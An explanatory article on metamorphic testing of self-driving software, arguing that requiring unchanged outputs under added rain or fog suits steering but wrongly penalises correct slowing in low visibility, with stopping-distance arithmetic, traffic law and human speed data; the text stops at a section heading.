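# When Self-Driving Tests Wrongly Require Unchanged Behaviour in Changed Conditions

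## Metamorphic relations and the tests that require driving to stay the same

Self-driving software has to cope with rain, fog, snow and darkness, and collecting enough real footage of each is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore add synthetic rain or fog to camera images from ordinary drives, run the driving software on both the original and altered images, and compare the outputs. In the best-known tests of this kind, the software passes if the outputs match or nearly match. Nobody has to work out the correct output for either image, so a computer can run the test on thousands of images unattended.

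A careful driver slows down in fog and leaves more room, so a test that requires the same output in fog as in sunshine may report good driving as a fault and pass bad driving. Whether that happens depends on which outputs the testers compare and how they interpret the added fog. The two tests that started the practice compared only steering, which is reasonable to expect to stay the same because weather doesn't change the radius of a bend.

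### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Often it is an expected value written down in advance. Chen and Tse (2021) use the term "oracle problem" for cases where no oracle exists or where applying one takes too long. Their example is a program that returns the sine of an angle to 99 decimal places, because there is no simple way to check the last digit.

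*Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, proposed a way to test programs whose answers are hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. If the connections run both ways, the shortest path from A to B must be as long as the shortest path from B to A, and a tester can check that without knowing either length beforehand. Chen and colleagues planted an error in one line of such a program, which then returned a plausible path of length 34. They showed that asking for the reverse journey, and for the same journey in two legs, would expose the error.

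The oracle problem is severe in driving. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, note that it can be hard to decide whether an autonomous system's behaviour meets its requirements. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, argue that fully specifying correct driving would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. Even for a single image of a road, there is usually no one correct steering angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations.

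### What a metamorphic relation is

The rule about the two journeys is a metamorphic relation. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) describes such a relation as a way of turning an existing input into a new one, together with a rule for how the two outputs must compare.

Their toy example is again the sine function. If a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), few people could say whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check whether the answers match. If they differ, at least one is wrong and the program has a fault. The original input (12) is called the source case, and the input made from it (π − 12) is the follow-up case. With a supply of random source cases, the whole procedure runs automatically.

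A broken relation shows that the program is faulty only if the relation is true of every correct program. Adigun and colleagues include this condition by defining a metamorphic relation as a *necessary* property of the function that the program is supposed to compute. Mathematics guarantees the relation for sine, but "the steering angle stays the same in fog" is a claim about driving, and whoever writes it down could be mistaken. If it is mistaken, the test will produce false alarms, reporting violations although the system behaved correctly on both inputs. Segura and colleagues mention that a relation may also have preconditions that restrict the source cases to which it applies.

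Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a broken sine program that returned 0.3 for every angle would still satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x). Wrong behaviour that satisfies the relation is a missed fault.

### Sameness, matching change and inequality

The output part of a metamorphic relation can take several forms, and much of the argument about driving tests concerns which form the tester picks.

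The simplest kind of metamorphic relation requires the output to stay the same when the input changes. It is usually called an invariance relation. Both sin(x) = sin(π − x) and the reversed journey are examples.

A relation can also require the output to change in step with the input, which mathematicians call equivariance. For example, sin(−x) = −sin(x), so flipping the sign of the input must flip the sign of the output. The program that always returned 0.3 fails this test. In general, if T is the change made to the input and S is the matching change to the output, a program p must satisfy p(T(x)) = S(p(x)). Requiring the output to stay the same is the special case in which S does nothing. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) shifted or rotated training images to make the car appear off-centre in its lane. They replaced the original steering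 label with one that would bring the car back to its proper position and heading within two seconds. This example comes from training rather than testing, but the reasoning is the same, because a known change to the image required a known change to the steering.

Other relations are inequalities, which require only that one output be larger or smaller than the other. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. When they tried this on Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. An inequality that specifies which way the output must change is a directional relation. *AutoMT* (2025), a system that uses a language model to turn traffic rules into test relations, includes one that requires the car to slow down when a red light is added at the roadside.

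Adigun and colleagues say it is a common misunderstanding of metamorphic testing that all metamorphic relations are equalities. Their own experiments show that even an equality needs some tolerance outside mathematics. They flew simulated drones along a route and back, and required the two flights to match to within a metre and three seconds. On one run, a drone was slow to register a waypoint and the times differed by about seven seconds. They attributed the delay to an overloaded computer, judged that it did not matter, and widened the time tolerance to ten seconds, which stopped the failures.

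### What a driving model puts out

"The output must stay the same" means little until one knows what the output is, and driving systems differ a good deal here.

Early neural networks for driving took in an image and produced only a steering command. DAVE-2, which Bojarski and colleagues built at NVIDIA, takes the image from one forward-facing camera and returns the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero when driving straight. Its data included about 72 hours of human driving, by day and night, in clear, foggy, snowy and rainy weather. The drivers were told to drive as they usually do. They may have slowed down in snow, but the network could not learn this from them because the steering angle was the only human signal in its training.

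DAVE-2 is an end-to-end model, one that learns the whole path from sensor data to driving output as a single task. Recent end-to-end models output more than DAVE-2 does. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes models that return both steering angles and acceleration commands, and dates Tesla's move to a single network, from camera input to vehicle control, to the 2024 release of version 12 of its driving software. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a wider shift in research from direct control commands towards waypoints and trajectories, which are plans for where the car will be over the next few seconds. A plan that ties positions to times fixes the speed as well as the path, so a test that requires the plan to stay the same in rain also requires the speed to stay the same, even if the tester didn't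 intend that.

The older design is modular. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a perception module that detects objects and estimates their positions and velocities, a prediction module that forecasts where they will go, a planning module that chooses a trajectory, and a control layer that converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the planner receives the predicted movements of other road users, the car's own location and map data, and returns a sequence of timed waypoints. The planner therefore never has to interpret the raw image.

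*TigAug* (2025) is a method for testing traffic light detection, which is a perception task. Its metamorphic relation for weather requires the detector to report the same lights after the tester adds any rain or snow to an image. This requirement is hard to dispute, since a red light is still red in the rain and the planner remains free to approach it more slowly.

An end-to-end model can combine perception and decision in a single output number. Bojarski and colleagues note that they could not cleanly separate the parts of their network that extract features from the parts that steer. The contrast with systems that separate perception from decision is now less sharp because, as Guan and colleagues point out, many current end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate representations, such as maps of occupied space. The models in the founding tests had no such representations.

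### DeepTest: rain and fog by filter

Tian and colleagues presented DeepTest at a software engineering conference in 2018. They tested three steering models, named Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had finished second, third and sixth in a public contest run by the online education company Udacity. Each model computed a steering angle from camera images.

DeepTest alters images in nine ways. Seven are simple operations: changing brightness, changing contrast, blurring, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating. The other two are rain and fog, which Tian and colleagues made by layering Adobe Photoshop effects. The tool can also search for combinations of alterations that activate as many of the network's neurons as possible, much as testers of ordinary software try to run every line of code.

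In its strict form, the relation requires the steering angle for the altered image to equal the angle for the original. Since that would flag harmless small differences, the working version allows a tolerance of λ times the model's average squared error on unaltered images. It also replaces the model's own angle for the original image with the angle the human driver chose on the original drive, so the way a person steered in clear air counts as correct for the same road in fog.

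Some alterations change the correct steering. If a picture is rotated by 30 degrees, for example, nobody can say what the steering should be without studying the rotated picture. Tian and colleagues therefore did not count violations from a simple alteration as faults if the alteration moved a model's average error too far from its error on the original pictures.

They did not apply the filter to rain and fog, on the grounds that "Rain and fog effects should produce same outputs as original images." They also exempted the combined alterations, because one alteration cannot be filtered out of a combination.

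A model's average error can jump because the right answer has changed or because the model is bad at that kind of picture, and the filter cannot distinguish the two. In the retraining experiment later in the same paper, Epoch's error was 0.10 on original images and 0.18 with fog, a wider gap than even the loosest filter setting in the study allowed. Without the exemption, the filter would probably have removed the fog images for that model, along with any real faults they exposed. The fog results therefore depend on a human judgement that fog does not change the right answer, which is reasonable for steering.

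Tian and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 10. These are the counts at the middle setting, λ = 5, with the number that they themselves rejected after looking at the images:

| | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain: violations | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Rain: false positives on manual check | 12 | 0 | 11 | 23 |
| Fog: violations | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Fog: false positives on manual check | 6 | 0 | 28 | 34 |

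(The running text of the paper has the two totals the wrong way round, with 4,448 for rain and 741 for fog. Its tables agree with each other and with the figures here.)

Rain and fog together account for 5,189 of the 6,339 faults that DeepTest reported at this setting, or about 82 percent. Most of the headline result therefore comes from the two alterations for which DeepTest assumed, without any filtering, that driving should stay the same.

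The manual check suggests that most of those violations were real faults. Tian and colleagues rejected about 3 percent of the rain cases and under 1 percent of the fog cases, although they rejected 11 of the 27 for Rambo in rain and call the check subjective and approximate. The uneven distribution across models also supports the test. If the relation had required something that good steering cannot achieve, all three models would probably have broken it at similar rates. Instead, Rambo produced over nine-tenths of the fog violations and Chauffeur nearly nine-tenths of the rain ones, which looks more like particular weaknesses in those networks. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance, though, with rain violations falling from 6,133 at the tightest setting to 63 at the loosest.

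The reviewers judged whether the steering looked safe, so their low rate of false positives cannot be assumed to hold for any other output.

### DeepRoad: snow and hard rain by neural network

Later in 2018, in *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues criticised DeepTest's images as unrealistic. They pointed out that real fog varies with depth, while DeepTest's fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph and its rain was a group of lines drawn over the original scene. If an image resembles nothing a car would meet, a change in steering may result from the unrealistic image rather than a fault in the model.

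They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain, then converted sunny frames from two highway drives in Udacity's data into snowy and rainy ones. They ran Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman, three steering models from the same contest, on the original and converted frames.

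The paper states that however the weather in the scene changes, "the driving behaviors are expected to be consistent" with those in the original. Its formula for this relation is narrower. It covers only the network's predicted steering angle, which must be the same for the converted image as for the original. In an earlier draft, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call exact equality "too strong to be practical", since a slightly different angle may be just as safe, and they count a violation only when the two angles differ by more than a set bound.

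Unlike DeepTest, DeepRoad compares the model's own steering across two pictures, so it needs no human steering records, but a model passes even if it is equally wrong in both pictures.

With a bound of 10 degrees, snow produced 11,635 violations for Autumn, 4,839 for Chauffeur and 334 for Rwightman. Raising the bound to 40 degrees cut Chauffeur's violations to 653 and Rwightman's to 14, but Autumn still had 10,239. In hard rain, Autumn had 5,279 violations at every bound from 10 to 40 degrees, so on each of those frames the added rain changed its predicted steering angle by more than 40 degrees. Cautious driving cannot explain changes that large. Requiring unchanged steering therefore identified a model that could not steer in the rain, whatever the requirement's flaws as a general rule.

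Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their image generator sometimes loses objects such as trees or cars. When this happens, the two pictures no longer show the same scene, so the relation does not apply. They also say that they tested steering accuracy but not speed adjustments.

The other half of DeepRoad is hard to reconcile with the talk of consistent behaviour. It compares each incoming image with the driving model's training images, rejects those that look too different and advises the human driver to take over. At one threshold that Zhang and colleagues consider, it would reject every rainy image in their sample, 85 percent of the snowy ones and 21 percent of the sunny ones. They present this as a safety improvement, but a car that returns control to the driver when it rains is not behaving as it does in sunshine. The sentence about driving behaviours therefore makes sense only if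 it refers to steering.

The same relation is still in use. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, added snow to the images reaching a DAVE-2 model in a simulator. They required the model's output to stay within a margin of the original, even though the snow partly hid the road, and used violations as crash warnings. The snow relation caught 141 of 196 crash cases and raised 72 false alarms, so about a third of its warnings were wrong. These results are some evidence that a shift in steering under added snow is a sign, though a noisy one, that the model is at risk of crashing.

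### From the steering wheel to the brakes

Neither DeepTest nor DeepRoad tested braking. Tian and colleagues explain that their three models did not support braking or acceleration, and they acknowledge that a complete driving model has to handle both. They add that their techniques "should be readily applicable to testing those outputs too" if the models support them.

The scope of this claim depends on what "techniques" means. The word could cover only the altered images, the search for combinations and the general idea of comparing two runs. A tester would then write new relations for braking, and the paper's conclusion does mention customising the relations when adapting DeepTest to other systems. But the paper proposes no relation for braking, and the example in its introduction is that a car should behave similarly under different lighting conditions, with no mention of steering. That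 example allows a broader reading, in which "techniques" includes the relations themselves and the rain and fog relation applies to braking in the same form as it does to steering.

Suppose a tester applied the steering test's assumption, that fog should not change the model's output, to braking. On a clear day a human driver holds a steady speed along a straight road, and the recording shows no braking. The tester adds fog to the recorded images. With less of the road visible, the model brakes gently. The difference exceeds the tolerance, and the program logs a fault. The assumption was reasonable for steering because fog does not change the shape of the road. For braking, it would hold only if fog did not affect the speed from which a car can stop in time.

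## Why safe speed and margins change with rain, darkness and blocked views

Fog does affect that speed, and a short calculation gives the amount. A car that has to stop first carries on at full speed while the driver, or the software, notices the obstacle and applies the brakes. At speed v and with reaction time t, it covers a distance of v × t in that interval. Braking then takes a further v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration. Sight distance, S, is how far ahead the driver or system can see that the road is clear. The car can stop for something standing at the edge of its view only if

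v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ S

The safe speed is the highest speed that satisfies this condition, v = √(a²t² + 2aS) − a·t. Bad weather can lower it by making the road slippery, which reduces a, or by shortening the view, which reduces S.

### A car at 90 km/h in fog

A car travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) on a straight, dry rural road needs about 82 m to stop. It covers 37.5 m during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and about 45 m while braking at 7 m/s². On a clear day the driver can see much further than 82 m.

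Fog then cuts the view to 50 m. If a stopped lorry appears at the edge of the fog, the car has 12.5 m left when the brakes start to work, and it hits the lorry at about 76 km/h. To stop in time, it must be travelling at no more than about 65 km/h. If the road is also wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the safe speed falls to about 54 km/h.

Suppose a van is parked at the roadside, and a person stepping out from behind it would come into view only 15 m ahead. On a dry road, the safe speed past the van is about 27 km/h.

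| Situation | Clear view | Braking | Safe speed | Car doing 90 km/h | Car doing 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, dry | 200 m | 7 m/s² | 156 km/h | no change | no change |
| Clear, wet | 200 m | 4 m/s² | 124 km/h | no change | no change |
| Fog, dry | 50 m | 7 m/s² | 65 km/h | must slow | no change |
| Fog, wet | 50 m | 4 m/s² | 54 km/h | must slow | no change |
| Parked van, dry | 15 m | 7 m/s² | 27 km/h | must slow | must slow slightly |
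| Parked van, wet | 15 m | 4 m/s² | 23 km/h | must slow | must slow |

The last column matters for testing because whether a car should slow down in fog depends on how fast it was going. A car doing 30 km/h needs about 17 m to stop on a dry road and 21 m on a wet one, so it can keep its speed when fog cuts visibility to 50 m. Keeping a speed of 90 km/h in the same fog would be dangerous.

These figures depend on the assumed braking. According to *Driving in adverse weather conditions*, a section of Britain's official Highway Code, stopping distances on wet roads are at least double those on dry roads. Braking at the assumed 4 m/s² lengthens the stop from 90 km/h by only about 40 percent. If the stopping distance doubles instead, the safe speed in the wet fog is closer to 45 km/h than 54. On ice, according to the same guidance, stopping distances can be ten times as long as on dry roads. At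 that distance, even the car doing 30 km/h would need about 175 m to stop and would have to slow down.

### Less grip, a shorter view and hidden road users

Rain and ice weaken braking, fog and darkness reduce visibility, and parked vehicles hide people. These conditions often occur together, but they call for different changes in driving.

Reduced grip lengthens the braking distance but not the reaction distance. On a straight road with 200 m of clear view, the car doing 90 km/h needs about 116 m to stop in the wet, well within its view, so the stopping rule does not require it to slow down. The gap to the car ahead should still grow. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* recommends a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, at least twice that on wet roads and up to ten times as much on ice. At 90 km/h, doubling the gap from two seconds to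 four increases it from 50 m to 100 m.

A car following another on a wet road needs a larger gap in case the car in front stops in a shorter distance, because it has better tyres or hits something. If both cars brake equally hard, the longer braking distance applies to both, and the car behind needs only enough room to react.

Grip also limits how fast a car can take a bend. If sideways grip falls in the same proportion as braking, from 7 to 4 m/s², the car's maximum speed through a given bend falls by about a quarter. The bend's radius stays the same, as the steering tests assumed, but the car should reach it at a lower speed. The Highway Code recommends braking on the straight before an icy bend.

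A shorter view requires a lower speed only when it is shorter than the car's stopping distance. A car at 90 km/h on a dry road needs 82 m to stop, so thin fog that leaves 150 m of view requires no braking, even though it makes the scene look quite different. At night, if dipped headlights reveal an unlit obstacle at 60 m, the safe speed on a dry road is about 73 km/h. The safe speed depends on how far the car's own sensors can detect obstacles. A car with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with its own laser light, may detect them as far away by night as by day, in which case it has less need to slow than a car with only cameras.

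A car that slows correctly in fog can also end up closer, in metres, to the car ahead while keeping the same gap in seconds. A two-second gap is 50 m at 90 km/h but only 30 m at 54 km/h.

The parked van differs from the other cases because most of the road may still be visible. The 15 m applies only to someone who might be standing behind the van. The car should slow as it approaches the van and can speed up after passing it.

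The car should also move over if there is room. A pedestrian then has further to walk before reaching the car's path, and the car can see around the van sooner. By similar triangles, if the camera is twice as far sideways from the van's side, a given point behind the van comes into view when the camera is twice as far from the van's corner. Moving over requires steering, so adding a van to a straight road can change the correct steering angle, while adding fog would not.

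### What the law requires

The stopping rule is also long-established in law. In the United States, the distance within which a driver must be able to stop is called the assured clear distance ahead. Courts developed the rule when deciding who was to blame for collisions, and states including Ohio and Michigan have since written it into statute. A speed that meets the rule can still be unlawful, because it can be careless for other reasons.

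German law has the most exact version of this rule. Section 3 of the country's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see. On roads so narrow that oncoming vehicles could be endangered, drivers must be able to stop within half that distance, since someone may be approaching from the other end. In fog that limits visibility to 50 m, halving the distance lowers the safe speed to about 39 km/h on a dry road and 34 km/h on a wet one.

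Section 3 also limits speed to 50 km/h when fog, snowfall or rain reduces visibility below 50 m, unless conditions call for a still lower speed. A car doing 50 km/h needs about 35 m to stop on a dry road and 45 m on a wet one, so that speed is suitable when visibility is just under 50 m. In thicker fog, the general rule requires a lower speed. Drivers also may not go so slowly that they obstruct traffic, unless they have good reason.

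The German provisions on margins depend less on the weather. Section 4 generally requires drivers to leave a gap large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly, which implies a larger gap on a slippery road. Section 5 requires motor vehicles overtaking pedestrians, cyclists or riders of small electric vehicles to leave at least 1.5 m of sideways clearance in built-up areas and 2 m outside them. These minimums don't change with the weather, so a driver who already leaves 2 m has no specific legal duty to leave more when it starts to rain.

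In Britain, The Highway Code advises driving at a speed that allows a stop "well within the distance you can see to be clear", and lists bad weather and night driving among the reasons to slow down. It also warns against treating the speed limit as a target. It says drivers should slow down before entering fog and then keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, whose rear lights can give a false sense of security. The word "should" marks these as recommendations, while the Code uses "must" for direct legal requirements. A driver who ignores the recommendations may still commit the offence of driving without due care.

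*Section 22350* of the California Vehicle Code (2024) forbids any speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent having due regard for weather, visibility", traffic and the road itself, but gives no formula for calculating that speed. Under *Vehicle Code section 22351*, a speed within the limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves that it broke this basic rule. A car that holds the posted limit in dense fog can therefore break the law, even if the same speed was legal on that road an hour earlier. Some testers have turned driver-handbook rules of this kind into metamorphic relations.

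### What human drivers do

Drivers slow down in bad weather, but usually by much less than the stopping rule would require. *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), collects freeway measurements showing that average speeds fall by 3 to 13 percent in light rain or snow, 3 to 16 percent in heavy rain and 5 to 40 percent in heavy snow. In low visibility, they fall by 10 to 12 percent. On city roads with traffic signals, speeds fall by 10 to 25 percent on wet pavement and by 30 to 40 percent on snow or slush.

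The ranges are wide because the underlying studies produced different results. A literature review in FHWA's *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather* cites a 1977 finding that wet pavement had no effect on interstate speeds. It also cites Smith and colleagues (2004), who found that rain cut speeds by 3 to 5 percent on two Virginia freeway links, with no significant difference between light and heavy rain. The review also reports that drivers may seek more sideways clearance, as well as longer gaps, when snow covers the lane markings.

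The more useful fog studies measure how far drivers could see. In a study of a rural Idaho interstate, summarised by FHWA, Kyte and colleagues (2001) found that speeds stayed near 122 km/h while visibility exceeded a kilometre. Below about 280 m, speed fell by 0.77 km/h for every 10 m of lost visibility. If that rate holds down to 50 m, drivers there would be about 18 km/h slower than in clear air, but still travelling at more than 100 km/h. They would have started slowing long before the stopping rule required it, but would be going far too fast at 50 m to stop within the distance they could see.

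McCann and Fontaine (2016), in *Investigation of Driver Speed Choice and Crash Characteristics During Low Visibility Events*, measured the gap between actual and safe speeds on Interstate 77 in Virginia, a mountain road with a history of fog pile-ups. They matched roadside speed records with readings from visibility sensors. These are the results at the foggiest point, converted to metric units:

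| Visibility | Safe speed | Average speed | Drivers above safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151–197 m | 89 km/h | 99 km/h | 74% |
| 110–151 m | 72 km/h | 98 km/h | 92% |
| 76–110 m | 56 km/h | 93 km/h | 98% |
| 47–76 m | 40 km/h | 82 km/h | 98% |

Drivers averaged 107 km/h in clear conditions. In the thickest fog in the table, they drove nearly a quarter slower, although the safe speed had fallen by more than half.

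The safe speeds here are stricter than those in the running example. They are based on a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking of 3.4 m/s², the usual assumptions in American road design, applied to the shortest view in each band. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a dry road, the safe speed rises from about 62 km/h at 47 m of view to 86 km/h at 76 m, so an average driver at the clearer end of that band could just have stopped. On a wet road, with braking of 4 m/s², the average driver was too fast throughout the band. The finding that people drive too fast for how far they can see holds under both sets of assumptions, but the "98 percent" figure depends partly on the more cautious set.

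Crash records also support this. McCann and Fontaine calculated about 8.5 times as many crashes per mile driven in low visibility as in clear conditions. Rear-end collisions made up 64 percent of the fog crashes, against 25 percent of the clear-weather ones. The sample has only 58 fog crashes over ten days, with 26 crashes on a single day, so the 8.5 figure is uncertain. But the larger share of rear-end crashes is what one would expect when drivers cannot stop within the distance they can see.

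On Interstate 64, another foggy Virginia road, drivers adjusted their speed to visibility much less. That road has lights set into the pavement along the edge lines, and McCann and Fontaine suggest that drivers who could follow the lane felt less need to slow down. They also mention that many drivers there were regular commuters who were used to the fog. If the lights are the reason, drivers were treating a good view of the lane as a good view of the road ahead, even though edge lights help with steering but don't reveal a stopped lorry.

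Human speeds in fog are therefore a poor standard for testing self-driving cars. A tester who used them as a reference, the way DeepTest used human steering, would correctly expect the car to slow down. But on roads like Interstate 77, the car often could not stop in time at those speeds.

Other drivers' speeds also affect what is safe, but the stopping formula accounts only for what lies ahead. A car that slows to 40 km/h in traffic averaging 82 km/h can stop for an obstacle, but the car behind may not be able to stop in time. When the Virginia road agency planned variable speed limits for Interstate 77, it worried that limits based only on stopping distance might widen the spread of speeds if only some drivers obeyed. It used McCann and Fontaine's measurements to set limits between existing speeds and safe ones. After the signs went live, average speeds fell by 2 to 5 mph at visibilities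 of 76 to 197 m, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The spread of speeds also narrowed, and crash rates in low visibility fell by more than half, though the crash data were limited.

### Planning for road users the car cannot see

A planner that considers only visible objects will hold its speed past a parked van, because no visible object is in its way. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three Waymo collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid the other party until late. The injuries were minor, and the official reports assigned no blame.

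Their remedy is a planner that treats the hidden area as possibly occupied. It computes every position an unseen vehicle could reach, given limits on its speed, acceleration and braking. It then generates many candidate speed profiles for the next few seconds and applies two checks to each. The profile must avoid a collision if visible traffic behaves as predicted and nothing emerges from the hidden area. It must also leave the car able, at every stage, to brake hard and avoid any vehicle that could be hidden there. Among the profiles that pass, the planner picks the one that is smoothest and closest to the desired speed, so the car slows only as much as the hidden area requires.

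Nyberg and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a single lane going over a crest, where the view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. The car had a target speed of 54 km/h, could brake at up to 5 m/s² and revised its plan every 0.2 seconds. With that interval as the reaction time, the stopping formula gives a safe speed of about 77 km/h at the start and 41 km/h at the crest, so the target speed was safe at first but later became too high.

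Three planners each approached a crest with the road clear and with a stationary vehicle hidden beyond it. The planner that ignored hidden objects kept close to its target speed and couldn't stop in time for the hidden vehicle. Another version added a safety filter, a separate check that overrides the plan when a hidden vehicle could make it unsafe. It drove on unchanged for about two seconds, then braked as if in an emergency, whether or not anything was there. It stopped just in time for the hidden vehicle, but on the clear road it then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The full planner slowed early and gently, and could also stop in time.

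The simulation is simple, with one lane, a known road shape and perfect detection of everything in view, so it doesn't show how often such a planner would succeed in traffic. The safety guarantee also depends on the car correctly estimating how far it can see, and a system that fails to detect poor visibility will compute the wrong hidden area. But the comparison shows why timing matters to a tester, because both planners that allowed for hidden vehicles could stop, yet over the same stretch of road one of them sometimes braked hard and sometimes accelerated.

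The right speed also depends on the vehicle, including how quickly its driver or software reacts. With the same brakes and 15 m of view, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react should drive at about 25 km/h, while this software could drive at 41 km/h.

### What Waymo says it does in bad weather

*Creating an all weather driver* (2025), from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says that the company's software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Waymo says the car also uses what it "feels" as well as what it sees, and draws inferences from other road users. This is a company's account of its own product, but it makes clear that Waymo intends speed to change with grip. Some of the information about grip reaches the car through its wheels, so a filter applied to a camera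 image does not change it.

Waymo also suspends service in some conditions. In March 2026 it told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that it monitors conditions in each city in real time and adjusts its operations to them. That November, it suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). By then, several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, Waymo paused rides again ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

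## The argument that blanket invariance is a wrong specification

Blanket invariance requires every output of a self-driving system, including speed and the gap to the car ahead, to stay the same whatever weather the tester adds to the image. A car that slows down on snow would violate this requirement, and so would a taxi service that stops running in a storm. The argument against blanket invariance has four steps.

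1. A metamorphic relation must hold for every correct system, on every input within the relation's stated scope.
2. For some of those inputs, the added weather changes the correct output.
3. On those inputs, a correct system therefore violates an invariance relation, while an insensitive model, whose output hardly responds to its input, satisfies it.
4. Training a model to satisfy the relation can therefore teach it the wrong behaviour.

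If the first three steps hold, blanket invariance is not a valid metamorphic relation for driving, no matter how many real faults it exposes. The fourth step is about what developers do with the test results.

A road seldom has a single correct speed, so "the correct output" is usually a range. Suppose that on the rural road from the earlier example, any speed from 70 to 100 km/h is acceptable in clear air, and nothing above 65 km/h is acceptable once fog cuts the view to 50 m. The two ranges don't overlap, so every correct system has to change its speed. If the clear-air range started at 60 km/h instead, a car that always drove at 62 km/h would be correct and would satisfy the relation. But a car that drove at 90 km/h in clear air and slowed to 65 km/h in fog would also be correct and would violate the relation, which is enough to show that the relation isn't a necessary property of correct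 driving.

### False alarms and missed faults

*GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) defines both kinds of error exactly. The tool automatically searches for metamorphic relations that fit a piece of Java code, so its developers needed a way to score bad candidates. A false alarm occurs when the relation is violated even though the program's output was correct for both inputs. A missed fault occurs when at least one output was wrong but the pair still satisfies the relation.

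One of their examples is a program that raises a whole number k to a power. The relation "lowering the exponent by one changes the result" holds for most values of k, but it fails when k is 0 or 1. For example, 1 to the eighth power equals 1 to the seventh. A test based on this relation would raise false alarms on those inputs even if the program were correct.

Ayerdi and colleagues can count both kinds of error because they treat the existing program as correct and plant faults in copies of it. Nobody can assume that a driving model is correct, so a person has to decide what the car should have done in each picture.

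An invented example applies the definitions to speed. It has 1,000 pairs of images, each showing a clear road and the same road in fog. In 300 pairs, the car is going too fast for the reduced visibility and should slow down. In the other 700, it is already slow enough and should hold its speed. The test requires the same speed in both images of every pair. Every model in the table drives correctly in clear air.

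| Model's behaviour in fog | Alarms | False alarms | Faults found | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows in exactly the 300 pairs that call for it | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Never slows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Slows in 150 of the 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Slows in all 300, and needlessly in 50 others | 350 | 300 | 50 | 0 |

A developer who ranked these models from fewest alarms to most would put the most dangerous one first. Improving the third model until it drove correctly would double its alarms. The model that never slows is also plausible. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about driving scenes, reports on a model whose accuracy stayed within about two points whether it received the images intact, blurred or not at all.

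### Violations as prompts for inspection

Testers can reply that a violation only prompts a human review. The program picks out suspicious pairs from many thousands, and a person checks them. The relation therefore only has to point to real faults often enough to be worth the reviewer's time, even if it doesn't hold for every correct system.

This argument has some merit, and DeepTest is the best evidence for it. Tian and colleagues looked through the violations at their middle setting and rejected 130 of 6,339, or about 2 percent. The share was higher for single alterations such as shearing or brightness, at 27 of 330, or about 8 percent, but reviewing those violations would still have been worthwhile. The snow relation in the digital twin experiment was correct about two-thirds of the time, which also makes it useful as a warning.

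Both of those relations concern steering. For speed, the fourth model in the table would give a reviewer 350 alarms, and one in seven would be a real fault. The reviewer would also need to know the car's speed and the visibility, because a list of violations doesn't show whether the braking was necessary.

In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) say this sorting is currently done entirely by hand, and they try to automate part of it. They tested a simple calculator on 100 random pairs of digits. One relation required the result to increase when both numbers were multiplied by the same constant greater than 1. For addition, it failed only when both digits were zero. For subtraction, it failed whenever the first number was smaller than the second. For example, 3 − 5 is −2, but tripling both numbers gives 9 − 15, which is −6. The calculator had no fault, so every violation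 came from a relation that didn't fit the inputs. They then used a data-mining method to find which inputs were associated with violations, and it recovered the rule about the smaller first number.

The same method might show that a driving model's violations cluster at high speeds and in thick fog. A cautious model would produce that cluster, but so might one that drives erratically in thick fog. Telling them apart requires knowing the right behaviour in those conditions, whereas everyone already knew the right answers for the calculator.

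Inspecting violations also doesn't catch missed faults. The model that never slows produces no violations, so nobody looks at its 300 dangerous pairs. A tester could treat violations as a warning sign without requiring every correct system to satisfy the relation. But a useful warning sign has to appear more often when something is wrong, and in the invented example violations appear more often when the driving is good.

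### Fog in the picture or fog on the road

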